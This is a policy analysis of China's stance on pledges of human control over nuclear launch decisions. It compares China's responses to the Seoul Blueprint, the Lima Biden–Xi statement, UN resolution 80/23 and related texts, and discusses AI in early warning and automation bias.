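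Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, makes the Chinese case in the same publication. He argues that if all five states committed to no first use, nuclear war among them would never break out. This assumes that all five would keep their word and that none would launch by accident. He makes a better, more modest argument that Russia and the United States might consider giving up launch on warning if such a pledge were in place. Leaders who did not have to fire before the warheads landed would have more time, and their armed forces would have less reason to hand parts of the assessment to software. This is probably the strongest argument for settling first use before human control, because doing so would ease one of the pressures to automate.

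Amy Woolf, an American specialist, doubts that a pledge would have this effect. A state could promise no first use and still keep all the forces and procedures it needs to launch promptly, so its rivals would feel the same pressure in a crisis. She adds that the first clear evidence of a violation might be a nuclear attack. The threat of nuclear use can also make governments more cautious in a conventional crisis, so removing it might make a conventional war more likely or more intense.

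In *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, Mount (2024) agrees that declarations alone would probably do little to change a crisis between the two countries. He sees more value in practical changes to plans and forces and in talks about what each side's weapons are for. A bare promise of no first use would be as hard for outsiders to check as a bare promise of human control. So although China can reasonably claim that its preferred pledge addresses a bigger danger, it can't reasonably claim that the pledge is easier to trust.

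### The replies of the other four

Woolf reports that the United States had not formally answered the proposal by October 2024. American officials had asked how a no-first-use policy fitted with China's growing arsenal and its apparent move towards launch on warning. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department raised the same doubt about the arsenal when a senator asked her that spring about a Chinese no-first-use proposal. She said several parts of the government would have to consider the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

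The reply became sharper in August, when a State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that the paper looked like "an attempt to deflect responsibility" for China's unwillingness to hold substantive talks. The official had some grounds for suspicion, because China had recently suspended its arms control consultations with the United States. But the accusation doesn't show that China was insincere about the policy itself, which it had promoted for sixty years.

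Russia responded more politely. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in August 2024 that the proposals contained "grains of reason", but that further steps depended on the West. Nikolai Sokov, the Russian contributor to the same publication as Woolf and Dai, expects Moscow to keep avoiding a public refusal because it relies on Chinese support. Russia dropped the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge in 1993, after its conventional forces had weakened, and its later doctrines allow nuclear use in a conventional war.

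British and French replies to the 2024 paper are harder to find. Sokov writes that both countries have consistently rejected no-first-use proposals and will probably do so again.

The first revision of the 2026 review conference's outcome document called on states to adopt no-first-use postures. The United States and Russia opposed the paragraph, while China said it was open to changes in the wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The second revision dropped the call for a declaration of no first use (Elbahtimy, *The Clock Ticks Down*, 2026).

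In 2024, the United States was asking China to promise human control of nuclear weapons, and China was asking the United States to promise no first use. Each government said it already had the policy it wanted the other to adopt, so its request required little of it and didn't look like much of a concession.

### Whether Chinese officials have linked the two pledges

Chinese officials do not seem to have said that they would withhold a promise of human control until they obtained a commitment to no first use. The link is an inference, mostly from the order in which they discuss nuclear dangers and how much attention they give each.

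The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction submitted by China* (2023) contains ten proposals. The first is no first use. The ninth, on emerging technologies, calls for an assessment of the security problems they create and for international rules drawn up through the UN. The paper does not propose human control of nuclear weapons. The order of the proposals may not be a ranking, but at a meeting in Geneva in July 2024, Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, called no first use "the most effective measure to reduce nuclear risks" (Shen, 2024, *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event “Nuclear Risk Reduction”*).

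Shen's speech is also the closest thing to an official version of the argument. He said China did not deny the importance of the "guardrails" some countries wanted, but preventing crises should take precedence over managing them. He objected to governments that provoke confrontation and then ask for guardrails to contain it, and warned that some of them were using risk reduction to change the subject from disarmament. A promise of human control is a guardrail in this sense, and the State Department had publicly asked China to make one about three months earlier. Shen may have had that request in mind, but he did not mention AI, and American officials had proposed other measures.

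Shen also said that countries protected by an ally's nuclear weapons should not obstruct no first use while presenting themselves as champions of disarmament. Japan is an obvious example. A working paper published by Japan's Foreign Ministry suggests that the nuclear-weapon states jointly commit to human control and involvement in decisions that could lead to nuclear use. A Chinese diplomat who shared Shen's opinion might see this proposal as a way for an American ally to appear active while its own protection still depended on the option of first use.

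After Lima, China continued to treat the subjects separately. In an April 2025 working paper, *Give Full Play to the Role of the NPT in Promoting Peace*, the Foreign Ministry again called for no first use but mentioned AI only as a technology that could help with the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

Both pledges do appear in China's national report of April 2026. The ministry describes the no-first-use commitment as China's most practical measure of transparency and, seven paragraphs later, records that Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not make either pledge a condition of the other. China's English wording of the Lima sentence matches the American account. China had left the sentence out of its white paper five months earlier, but its inclusion in a formal NPT report weakens the idea that officials regarded it only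 as something Xi had once said to Biden.

Analysts have gone only slightly further than officials in linking the two pledges. Jeremy Chan came closest, forecasting that China might hold back partly because of the dispute over no first use. Other experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled support both for never using nuclear weapons and for keeping powerful weapons under human control, but they did not say that it wanted one pledge before the other. Asia Financial's May 2024 report on the American request also mentioned China's call in February for the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty with each other first, but this does not show that the Chinese government had connected the two.

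### Larger arsenals first

That February call combined no first use with China's other long-standing demand, that the states with the largest arsenals, by which it means the United States and Russia, act before the rest. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 deployed strategic warheads under New START, and Russia declared 1,549. In its 2026 national report, China describes its force as "nowhere near" theirs and calls it unfair and unrealistic to ask China to join their disarmament talks at this stage. It wants them to make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, after which the other nuclear states could join "when conditions are ripe".

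This affects how China reads any text that puts the five nuclear states on the same footing. The first revision of the 2026 outcome document called on them to make future arms control multilateral soon, and China objected on 14 May. The Arms Control Association attributes this objection partly to the American proposal for five-way strategic talks, which took no account of China's own ideas, including its proposed no-first-use treaty. From Beijing's position, if all five leaders make the same promise about AI, a state with thousands of warheads gets as much credit as one with hundreds, without having to remove any.

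China is less consistent than its statements suggest about wanting the states with larger arsenals to move first. Its proposed no-first-use treaty would bind all five nuclear-weapon states equally from the first day, and the statements it joined in 2000 and 2022 also applied to all five. The demand that larger arsenals move first therefore seems to cover cuts and the talks that might lead to them, and it gives China little reason to refuse a common rule of conduct.

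How much each commitment would restrict China explains its priorities better than principle does. No first use would require the other four nuclear-weapon states to change their policies, while China could keep its own. A demand for cuts by the states with the largest arsenals would also leave China's forces unaffected. A commitment to human control, particularly a broad one, might restrict China as much as any other state.

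### A promise made without no first use

Xi affirmed the statement on human control in Lima in November 2024, four months after China submitted its treaty proposal, without obtaining an American pledge on first use. This suggests that China had not made no first use a condition. China had accepted smaller steps before, such as the 1998 declaration with the United States on targeting and the 2022 leaders' statement, and kept asking for more.

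The 2026 review conference provides a weaker test of the same point. The second revision no longer called for a declaration of no first use but kept the clause on human control, so delegates briefly considered the combination that China is supposed to find objectionable. If the order of the pledges had been a firm principle for China, this would have been a natural time to defend it publicly, but the reports do not mention a Chinese protest.

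A defender of the view can reply that Lima was different because the sentence stood on its own, so Xi accepted nothing about American doctrine by affirming it. Signing the 2022 paper would have required more, since the same list of commitments says that nuclear use would be considered in extreme circumstances of self-defence, which can include a conventional attack. That would have been hard to reconcile with China's six decades of opposition to first use. In May 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still criticising the United States by name for its first-use policy.

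This reply works well for the 2022 paper but less well for the Seoul Blueprint, which took only the sentence on human control from the Western list. China could easily have endorsed the Blueprint with an added sentence about no first use if it was troubled that the words "sovereign decisions" might be read as accepting that a government may decide to strike first.

China's abstention on resolution 80/23 is harder still to explain this way. The sponsors had no doctrine of first use to protect, and they demanded human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", according to the United Nations. China could have supported the text as a demand on the four nuclear states that opposed it, and repeated its call for no first use in an explanation of its vote. Its abstention suggests that it had another objection, most likely to the resolution's breadth.

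## The view that China is keeping its technical options open

On this view, China accepts that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it abstained on resolution 80/23 because the text was too broad. It avoids the broader promise because it may want AI to read its sensors, assess an attack or pass on orders, and because it thinks rivals are more cautious when they don't know how its command system works. Tong Zhao mentioned similar concerns among the possible reasons for China's decision in Seoul, though he could not say whether they were the main one.

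### From riding out an attack to launching on warning

For decades, China planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever weapons survived, so it had little need for speed. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Officers could confirm an attack from the damage, so analyzing a radar track two minutes faster would not have helped.

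That plan depends on enough missiles surviving. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, attributes the growth of the arsenal mainly to Chinese fears that American strikes on its missiles, combined with missile defences, would leave it unable to retaliate. Zhang puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads, up from about 290 in 2019, and counts some 320 new silos since 2020. The silos can be found in satellite images, but China could avoid losing the missiles inside them by launching on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive.

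The US Defense Department thinks China has most of the equipment it needs to fire back before incoming missiles explode. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) summarises the department's latest annual assessment, from December 2025. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert in time for China to respond before anything explodes. The department also believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos. The Arms Control Association reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the department took as a sign that China could launch many from silos rapidly.

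Independent scholars agree more on the direction in which China's nuclear posture is moving than on how far it has moved. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, lists five radar sites between Xinjiang and the east coast and three satellites that China describes as communications satellites. She concludes that China is probably adopting what its military writers call early warning counterstrike (预警反击). Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the sensors, alert forces and command structure for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet.

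The main reason for doubt is how few Chinese warheads may be on missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 might have been in January 2026, and calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no warhead in peacetime and could not be launched within half an hour in response to a surprise attack.

China has not confirmed any of this, and a clear statement would be awkward for it. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, describes launch on warning, or firing after the enemy has launched but before its warheads explode, as compatible with no first use. But Fu Cong, a former head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, has said that launch on warning would violate the no-first-use pledge. A 2020 book with the same title leaves out the passage and recommends high alert and quick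 reactions. Cheng thinks the new wording was meant to support readiness without a commitment to fire before impact.

### How little time there would be

The timeline below shows why a state that wants this option would think about automation. The satellite and first-alert times come from the Pentagon. The others are rough assumptions: a missile flight of 30 minutes from the United States or 15 from a submarine closer to China, and five minutes to send the order, authenticate it and fire.

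| Event | Minutes after launch from the United States | Minutes after launch from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirms the attack | 18 | 8 |
| Last moment to give the order | 25 | 10 |
| First warhead explodes | 30 | 15 |

If the leadership waits for the radar, it has seven minutes in the first case and two in the second. In that time, staff have to work out the size of the attack, reach Xi, brief him and get an answer. Cheng cites an earlier estimate by Kristensen that a Chinese posture of this kind would leave "a couple of minutes" to deliberate. Acting on the satellite alone would give the leadership 21 minutes or six minutes, but the decision would rest on one type of sensor.

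Software could recover some of that time. It could merge the satellite and radar data as they arrive, predict where the warheads will land and have a list of responses ready before Xi picks up the phone. He would then have the time his staff saved to make the decision. A Chinese officer could therefore argue, with some justification, that using AI in the assessment gives the leader more control over the decision, and that requiring people at every step would leave him less time for the most important one.

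This pressure applies only to a state that insists on being able to launch before incoming missiles hit. China could reduce it by relying more on mobile missiles and submarines, which are harder to destroy in a first strike, and by waiting until an attack has landed before retaliating.

### What Chinese specialists want from AI

Chinese specialists see the same opportunity. Several of those covered in a 2025 survey of Chinese writing, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, expect AI to screen warning data, tell real alarms from false ones and suggest responses to commanders who would otherwise have too much information. APLN's *China and AI-Military Integration* reports that some analysts see military AI more broadly as a chance to "overtake on a curve" (弯道超车), a Chinese expression for passing a leading rival during a period of change.

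The most relevant research concerns sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors into one result. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes studies by researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, who want to use fusion to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Fusion also reduces the effect of an error in any one sensor and allows the system to keep working if one fails.

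But fusion can weaken an important safeguard. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the American military requires two different kinds of sensor, normally an infrared satellite and a radar, to detect an attack independently before it would retaliate. Sunlight on cloud might cause a false alarm from the satellite but should not affect the radar. If the officer sees only a fused score of 97 per cent, she may not be able to tell whether the radar detected anything.

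Richter and Tom think China probably lacks this safeguard, though they admit that outsiders cannot know this with high confidence. Korda reads the Pentagon's description as a system much like the American and Russian ones, in which each kind of sensor checks the other. China clearly has both kinds of sensor, so the dispute is over whether its procedures require both to agree.

They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, meaning real attacks that the system misses, while American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese concern makes sense for a country with a smaller arsenal, which could lose much of it by missing one attack. However, adjusting a detector to miss fewer attacks usually causes more false alarms.

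Other Chinese experts are wary. Some point out that there is little data for training a nuclear warning model, and that an enemy could feed it misleading signals. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance whom Saalman cites, warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. Neither side's articles amount to a government plan, but a government that had heard both sides might well decline to settle the question in an international text.

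### Control from the top

China's leaders control their nuclear weapons strictly, which is the main evidence against a plan to hand launch decisions to a machine. Cunningham (2024) distinguishes negative control, which prevents any launch the leaders have not ordered, from positive control, which ensures that their orders get through. China has put negative control first. Its leaders set the priorities of the command system in 1967, and when strict control conflicted with keeping more missiles safe from attack, they chose control. An automatic launcher would reverse that choice, because it guarantees retaliation by removing the people who could stop it.

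Xi has made the system more centralised. Cheng infers from this, and from Xi's repeated purges of the missile force's leadership, that Xi would be reluctant to give officers advance permission to launch. Xi would have similar reasons to distrust a computer program. The Pentagon blames corruption in procurement for faults such as malfunctioning silo lids, and the military presumably buys some of its software through the same channels.

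In 2021 a writer in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited false alarms in the United States in 1980 and the Soviet Union in 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom judge that China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system.

Some signs suggest that speed now matters more to China than it used to. Richter and Tom report that a research director in the missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. RSIS (2025) says it is unclear how much influence China's nuclear scientists, who have urged restraint in the past, still have now that power is concentrated around Xi. The leaders who chose control over survivability also expected to ride out an attack, and the choice is harder for a leader who wants to fire within 25 minutes.

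Strict control is a good reason to expect Xi to keep the decision for himself, but a poor reason to expect him to keep AI out of early warning. A leader who distrusts his generals might even want software to send him radar data directly, rather than have a chain of officers interpret it first. The tradition of central control therefore explains why Xi gave up so little by making the narrow promise in Lima, but it doesn't show that he would give up as little by making the broad one.

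### What the broad promise would rule out

The argument from ambiguity is weaker than the argument from early warning. Ambiguity has some value to China, because an American planner considering a strike on the silos has to allow for the possibility that they will be empty when the warheads arrive. This doubt may deter him even if China cannot yet launch on warning. But signing the broad promise would not remove the doubt, because China would not have to reveal which silos are on alert or when it would fire. The planner would mainly learn that no missile is launched without a human decision, which Xi has already said. A wish for ambiguity better explains why China might resist publishing a nuclear AI policy, as asked for in resolution 80/23, than why it did not endorse the Seoul clause.

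The fear of losing useful technology also depends on reading the wording strictly, which the United States does not seem to do. Saalman reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same testimony he repeated that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of nuclear command systems, mostly in early warning and signals processing.

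China could sign the statement and interpret it the same way as the country that helped write it. China could then claim to have kept the promise as long as an officer reviewed the combined assessment before it went to Xi.

### Whether such a pledge is worth anything

Critics can fairly object that nobody could verify a commitment to human control. Satellites can photograph a silo but not the software in a command centre. Even silos are hard to assess. Korda's team regularly studies commercial satellite images of the three new silo fields and has not found enough evidence to confirm that more than 100 of the silos hold missiles. If outsiders can't tell whether a silo contains an 18-metre missile, they have little hope of telling whether a person or a program read the radar track. A state could also pass an inspection with a system that only advises, then update the software the next day so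 that the system acts on its own.

Saalman writes that China's definition of human control is still unclear, and that its secrecy makes it hard to tell which stages of a nuclear decision the phrase covers. She and the Jamestown Foundation survey Chinese writing that is mostly about where AI would help or cause harm, with little on what a person must know or do to be in control. China has told the UN that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by law and manage the risks of "acceptable" ones. If it treated nuclear systems the same way, it might put an automatic launcher in the first group and warning software in the second, but that is a guess.

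Some weapons also have both conventional and nuclear roles. Crews can switch the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach Guam, between conventional and nuclear warheads in the field. The United States requires human control over nuclear decisions but only human judgment over conventional force, and Saalman notes that the two standards could be difficult to apply to such weapons. A program that helps pick targets for a DF-26 might be acceptable while the missile carries a conventional warhead but break the promise once crews fit a nuclear one.

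Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, is the most serious problem because it can make a promise of human control ineffective even when everyone keeps it. In 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who were in control throughout but had very little time, accepted the classification.

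The problem is worse in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a program examines 100 puzzling signals a year and correctly identifies harmless ones 99.9 per cent of the time. It will raise a false alarm about once a decade. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, any given alarm is about a hundred times more likely to be false than true. An officer who has seen the program perform well for nine years may not realize this. Richter and Tom expect that operators under the pressure of an incoming strike may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

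The broad promise, unlike the narrow one, covers the stage at which this would happen, but it sets no standard for that stage. It could have required officers to see each sensor's report separately, or to practise overruling the machine.

### The case for making the pledge anyway

Defenders of such pledges can accept all this and still think the pledges are useful. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, treats the Lima agreement as a sign of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Such a consensus can affect the arguments inside a government, even though it does not stop a determined one. A Chinese officer who opposes an automatic system can now quote Xi, which is a much stronger position than quoting a newspaper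 article about 1983.

A pledge also gives officials a reason to meet, and they could usefully discuss technical questions. Richter and Tom suggest checking whether fused data is used only to advise the people who assess an attack, and whether each type of sensor has its own algorithm. American and Chinese officers could compare their practice on both points without revealing how well their radars work. Saalman also thinks specific functions of AI are a better starting point for talks than general statements of policy.

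It is hard to argue that the Lima sentence has led China towards technical talks so far, because China still seems unwilling to accept even a simple measure such as notice of missile launches. According to Korda, the Pentagon sees no Chinese interest in wider arms control talks or in an agreement for the two countries to notify each other of launches. Such notices would directly prevent some false alarms, and they do not require agreement on what human control means.

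### If signing costs little

The critics' case is a problem for the view that China is protecting its technical options. If the commitment is loosely worded and impossible to verify, and the United States continues to put AI into its own command system, signing would hardly restrict China. A government that expected to ignore the commitment, or to read it as loosely as the United States does, would have little reason to refuse. Fear of constraint can therefore explain China's behaviour only if China takes the broad wording more seriously than the critics do.

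The three Western governments promised to continue a policy they already had, but China is still designing its early-warning system, so a Chinese promise could influence the design. Cheng notes that it is not certain how much delegation or verification the system will involve. Officials would have to consider the promise each time they chose between an analyst and a program. Even an unverifiable rule can matter to the people who are supposed to follow it, particularly if Xi himself has endorsed it.

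Beijing may also worry about what would follow a signature. Sullivan had described the Lima sentence as a beginning, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask what the Americans wanted next. Signing the broader text would invite questions about which actions are critical and how China controls them, and China would have to describe its command system to answer. Shanahan's article shows how easily a commitment can be described as broader than it was. The leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but he describes them as having also agreed to human control over its execution. A cautious government might prefer not to sign the broader text and see how others interpreted that.

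Both arguments are plausible, but they are inferences about how Chinese officials read a text they have not publicly discussed. They also imply that China's objection should fade once it has settled how its early-warning system works and who checks the alarms. It could then promise to continue its existing practice, as the Western governments did in 2022. If it still refuses, either its system involves too little human judgment to fit even a loose reading of the text, or it has been refusing for reasons other than the wording.

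## How the three explanations fare against the record

All three explanations can account for China's absence from the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024, so that absence is little evidence for one over the others. Other texts are more useful because the explanations predict different responses from China.

If China mainly objects to Western forums and authors, it should decline texts by the United States and its allies but accept similar ones from the UN or ones that China helped write. If it gives no first use priority over human control, it should decline any pledge on human control that isn't paired with a pledge of no first use. If it wants to keep its options open for AI in early warning and command, it should accept vague texts and the narrow promise but avoid the broad one.

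The table applies these rules to nine texts. The predictions are inferences, because the analysts who favour each explanation have not set out such tests. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction, usually because the text contains no clause on human control of nuclear weapons.

| Text | Forum and authors | No first use first | Technical options | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
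| Five leaders' statement, January 2022 | Join | – | Join | Joined |
| Western working paper, July 2022 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stayed out, perhaps without being asked |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Decline | – | Endorse | Endorsed |
| American declaration, November 2023 | Decline | – | – | Did not join |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Did not endorse |
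| Biden–Xi sentence, November 2024 | Accept | Decline | Accept | Accepted |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Vote in favour | – | Vote in favour | Almost certainly voted in favour |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Vote in favour | Withhold support | Withhold support | Abstained |
| A Coruña Declaration, February 2026 | Decline | – | – | Did not endorse |

The technical explanation is right in all seven rows where it makes a prediction. The forum explanation covers all nine rows and is wrong about two, The Hague and resolution 80/23. The no-first-use explanation covers only four and is wrong about Lima. These scores deserve limited trust because analysts knew how most of the cases had turned out when they proposed the explanations, two of the rows do not distinguish between the explanations, and several things changed from each text to the next.

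### The texts before Seoul

The five leaders' statement and the Western working paper came out less than seven months apart, but they had different authors and a different range of commitments, and relations with Russia had changed in between. China may also never have had the chance to join the working paper. Comparing the two documents therefore reveals almost nothing about why China was missing from the Western one.

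The Hague and Seoul summits are easier to compare. The Netherlands and South Korea helped to host both, the United States supported both texts and Russia was absent from both. But by the second summit South Korea had become the main host, with the United Kingdom among its partners, and the Seoul text was longer and more specific and included the nuclear clause. Between the two summits, Xi had also announced his AI initiative, the United States had appealed for a promise of human control and China had suspended arms control consultations.

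The change of hosts is too small to explain much, unless China minded British involvement far more than Dutch involvement. The change in content is a more likely explanation, but the nuclear clause was only one of the additions.

The American declaration comes closer to testing the clause by itself, because the United States issued it with the clause in February 2023 and without it in November. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department told the UN that month that many governments had welcomed the clause but that the subject needed much more discussion. She said the United States had removed the clause "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which quotes her, says it is unclear which states other than China balked at the clause, or exactly why.

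The article therefore treats China as one of the objectors. Su and colleagues instead attribute the deletion to doubts among countries without nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true. If China objected to the clause in 2023, that would be the most direct evidence that it disliked the broad wording, and the press coverage of Seoul would be more accurate than the other evidence suggests.

China still did not join after the United States removed the clause, so something else was enough to keep it out. China may also have objected to the clause, since a government with two objections will stay out when only one is resolved. The most likely remaining reason is that the declaration was American, because China had endorsed general language on military AI in The Hague nine months earlier. This is a slightly shaky inference, because the American text also had more specific measures than the Call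 to Action, and the United States had changed other parts of it since February.

### From Seoul to Lima

China declined the Seoul clause and accepted the Lima sentence within ten weeks, but the two texts and their settings differed in almost every respect. The Seoul clause was broadly worded and was part of a long document from a summit of about a hundred governments. The Lima sentence was narrower and came from a meeting of two governments, in a paragraph that China had probably helped to write. Xi made the Lima commitment himself, when Biden was about to leave office.

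The forum and technical explanations both predict this result, so it doesn't show which is right. Biden and Xi's earlier meeting in California, in November 2023, helps a little to distinguish them, because the bilateral setting and the American interest in the subject were the same. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the South China Morning Post had reported that the two leaders were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They agreed to hold talks instead.

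A meeting between equals was therefore not enough in 2023. Experts had doubted the report because neither government seemed willing to accept a binding limit, and the 2024 sentence was not binding. The officials had also had another year to prepare it. It is unclear what wording the Americans proposed in California. If they offered the broad promise in 2023 and the narrow one in 2024, that would strongly support the technical explanation. If the wording was the same both times, preparation or bargaining would explain the delay better.

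CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, suggests instead that China agreed to the Lima statement because it was shaken by reckless talk of nuclear war, above all by Vladimir Putin. This could have made Xi more willing to say something reassuring, but Russian threats were already familiar by November 2023. The same worry should have made the Seoul text more attractive two months before Lima.

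### Two votes on the same day

The most informative comparison is between the general resolution on military AI and the nuclear resolution, 80/23, both of which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. China supported the general resolution and abstained on the nuclear one. Two American allies led the general resolution, whereas Bolivia and Brazil were among the countries that joined the six original sponsors of the nuclear one, according to the UN General Assembly. If China dislikes Western drafting, it should have been more favourable to the nuclear text.

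The content clearly mattered to China here, but it is harder to tell whether China objected mainly to the demand for human control or to the call for published policies.

China's position on another text, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament, points to publication as the explanation. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the Chinese delegate repeating China's view that transparency should be voluntary and announcing votes against the paragraphs that China thought imposed a uniform standard. China could easily have objected to the call for published policies in resolution 80/23 on the same grounds.

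But China could have asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control in resolution 80/23, supported it, and then abstained on the resolution as a whole. It was among the countries that requested separate votes on Japan's resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will. On resolution 80/23, the other four nuclear-weapon states made the requests, and the committee voted separately on only two paragraphs, one about the technical flaws of AI and one that put the subject on the next session's agenda. China may have thought a separate vote on human control was not worth the trouble, or it may have disliked that demand too.

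China explained its abstention to the committee. RSIS summarises its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but this leaves China's position unclear because those states gave two different kinds of reason. Russia called the text premature and wanted states with nuclear weapons to discuss the subject first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also complained that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. The three Western nuclear states said the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command.

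If China's reasons were closer to Russia's, they support a revised forum explanation, in which China considers a meeting of nuclear powers the right place for the subject and the UN almost as unsuitable as REAIM. If they were closer to the Western reasons, they support the technical explanation. The white paper China published four days before the vote fits the second reading somewhat better. In the text carried by China Daily, the government says it is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. It doesn't mention AI there, but the resolution was about these systems.

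### How the other nuclear-armed states behaved

China's abstention looks less distinctive beside India's, because India also has a no-first-use policy. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India's delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the narrow promise. The delegate then argued that AI might improve nuclear command, that governments did not yet share an understanding of the main concepts and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

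India, also a nuclear-armed state, has likewise accepted the narrow promise and withheld support from a broad text. It gave its reasons openly, and none concerned Western authorship. Nor did it ask for a no-first-use pledge in exchange. China may have had different reasons, but its behaviour can be explained without factors specific to China.

Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, including the nuclear clause, but then abstained on resolution 80/23. RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked risks beyond command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and disclose information about them. Since a government can accept a broad promise in one text and still decline to vote for a broad demand in another, China's abstention is weak evidence that it would reject the Seoul wording in every setting.

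Countries without nuclear weapons also abstained, accounting for 41 of the 44 abstentions. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, said it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Even Switzerland, which voted in favour, complained that the text did not deal with what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. A government could therefore object to the resolution without having secret plans for automated early warning.

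The Western votes are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the technical explanation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had made the broad promise in 2022, yet they opposed resolution 80/23 partly because they wanted it to acknowledge the benefits of AI in nuclear command. They evidently believe the promise allows them to keep using the technology, so the technical explanation still depends on China reading the promise more strictly.

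Russia has been more consistently opposed than China, at the UN in 2025 and, according to reports, at the 2026 NPT review conference. Russia's objection that nobody has defined human control would apply to the Lima sentence as much as to resolution 80/23, yet China accepted the Lima sentence without a definition.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction from China since 2024. It endorsed the Blueprint, then voted against both UN texts and stayed out of the A Coruña declaration. The Arms Control Association connects the votes to Trump's wish to win a race for dominance in AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, had already noted in April 2025 that the new administration might prefer to move away from multilateral governance.

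The United States and China therefore both declined to join the declaration in A Coruña, possibly for different reasons. China still took part in the discussion, and its delegation, led by Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry, presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China has also not been the most prominent opponent of rules for autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome that governments accepted in Geneva in November 2026 to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

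Fairly little of the record is unique to China. It is the only nuclear-armed state that endorsed the first REAIM text, declined the second and then affirmed human control at a summit with its main rival. Its behaviour at the UN is close to India's and milder than that of the other four nuclear-weapon states.

### Where the analysts disagree

Published analyses mostly explain one text or one kind of forum, and they disagree about whether China is a special case. RSIS attributes China's abstention to a wish, shared by all nuclear powers, to prevent even non-binding resolutions from creating expectations about their weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, similarly finds that the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits the resolution, but says rivalry and uneven commitments do too. Saalman gives more weight to who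 runs the forum, at least in describing which forums China has avoided.

RSIS has the better account of the UN vote, but it cannot explain Seoul, because the United States and Pakistan endorsed a nuclear clause there and China did not. Saalman's pattern fits Seoul but not The Hague or resolution 80/23.

Two other analysts combine the explanations. Arthur Herman told Fox News that China is wary of agreements it did not design and also sees multilateral efforts as attempts to limit its military use of AI. This would explain why China did not endorse the American declaration, which the technical explanation does not address if it concerns only nuclear systems. But it is hard to square with China's acceptance of multilateral texts on military AI in The Hague and at the UN. Zhao suggests that China joins discussions but avoids specific commitments, which fits both the refusal and the acceptances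 better. The narrow promise would still have to be an exception, presumably one China could accept because it had no wish to let a machine make the decision.

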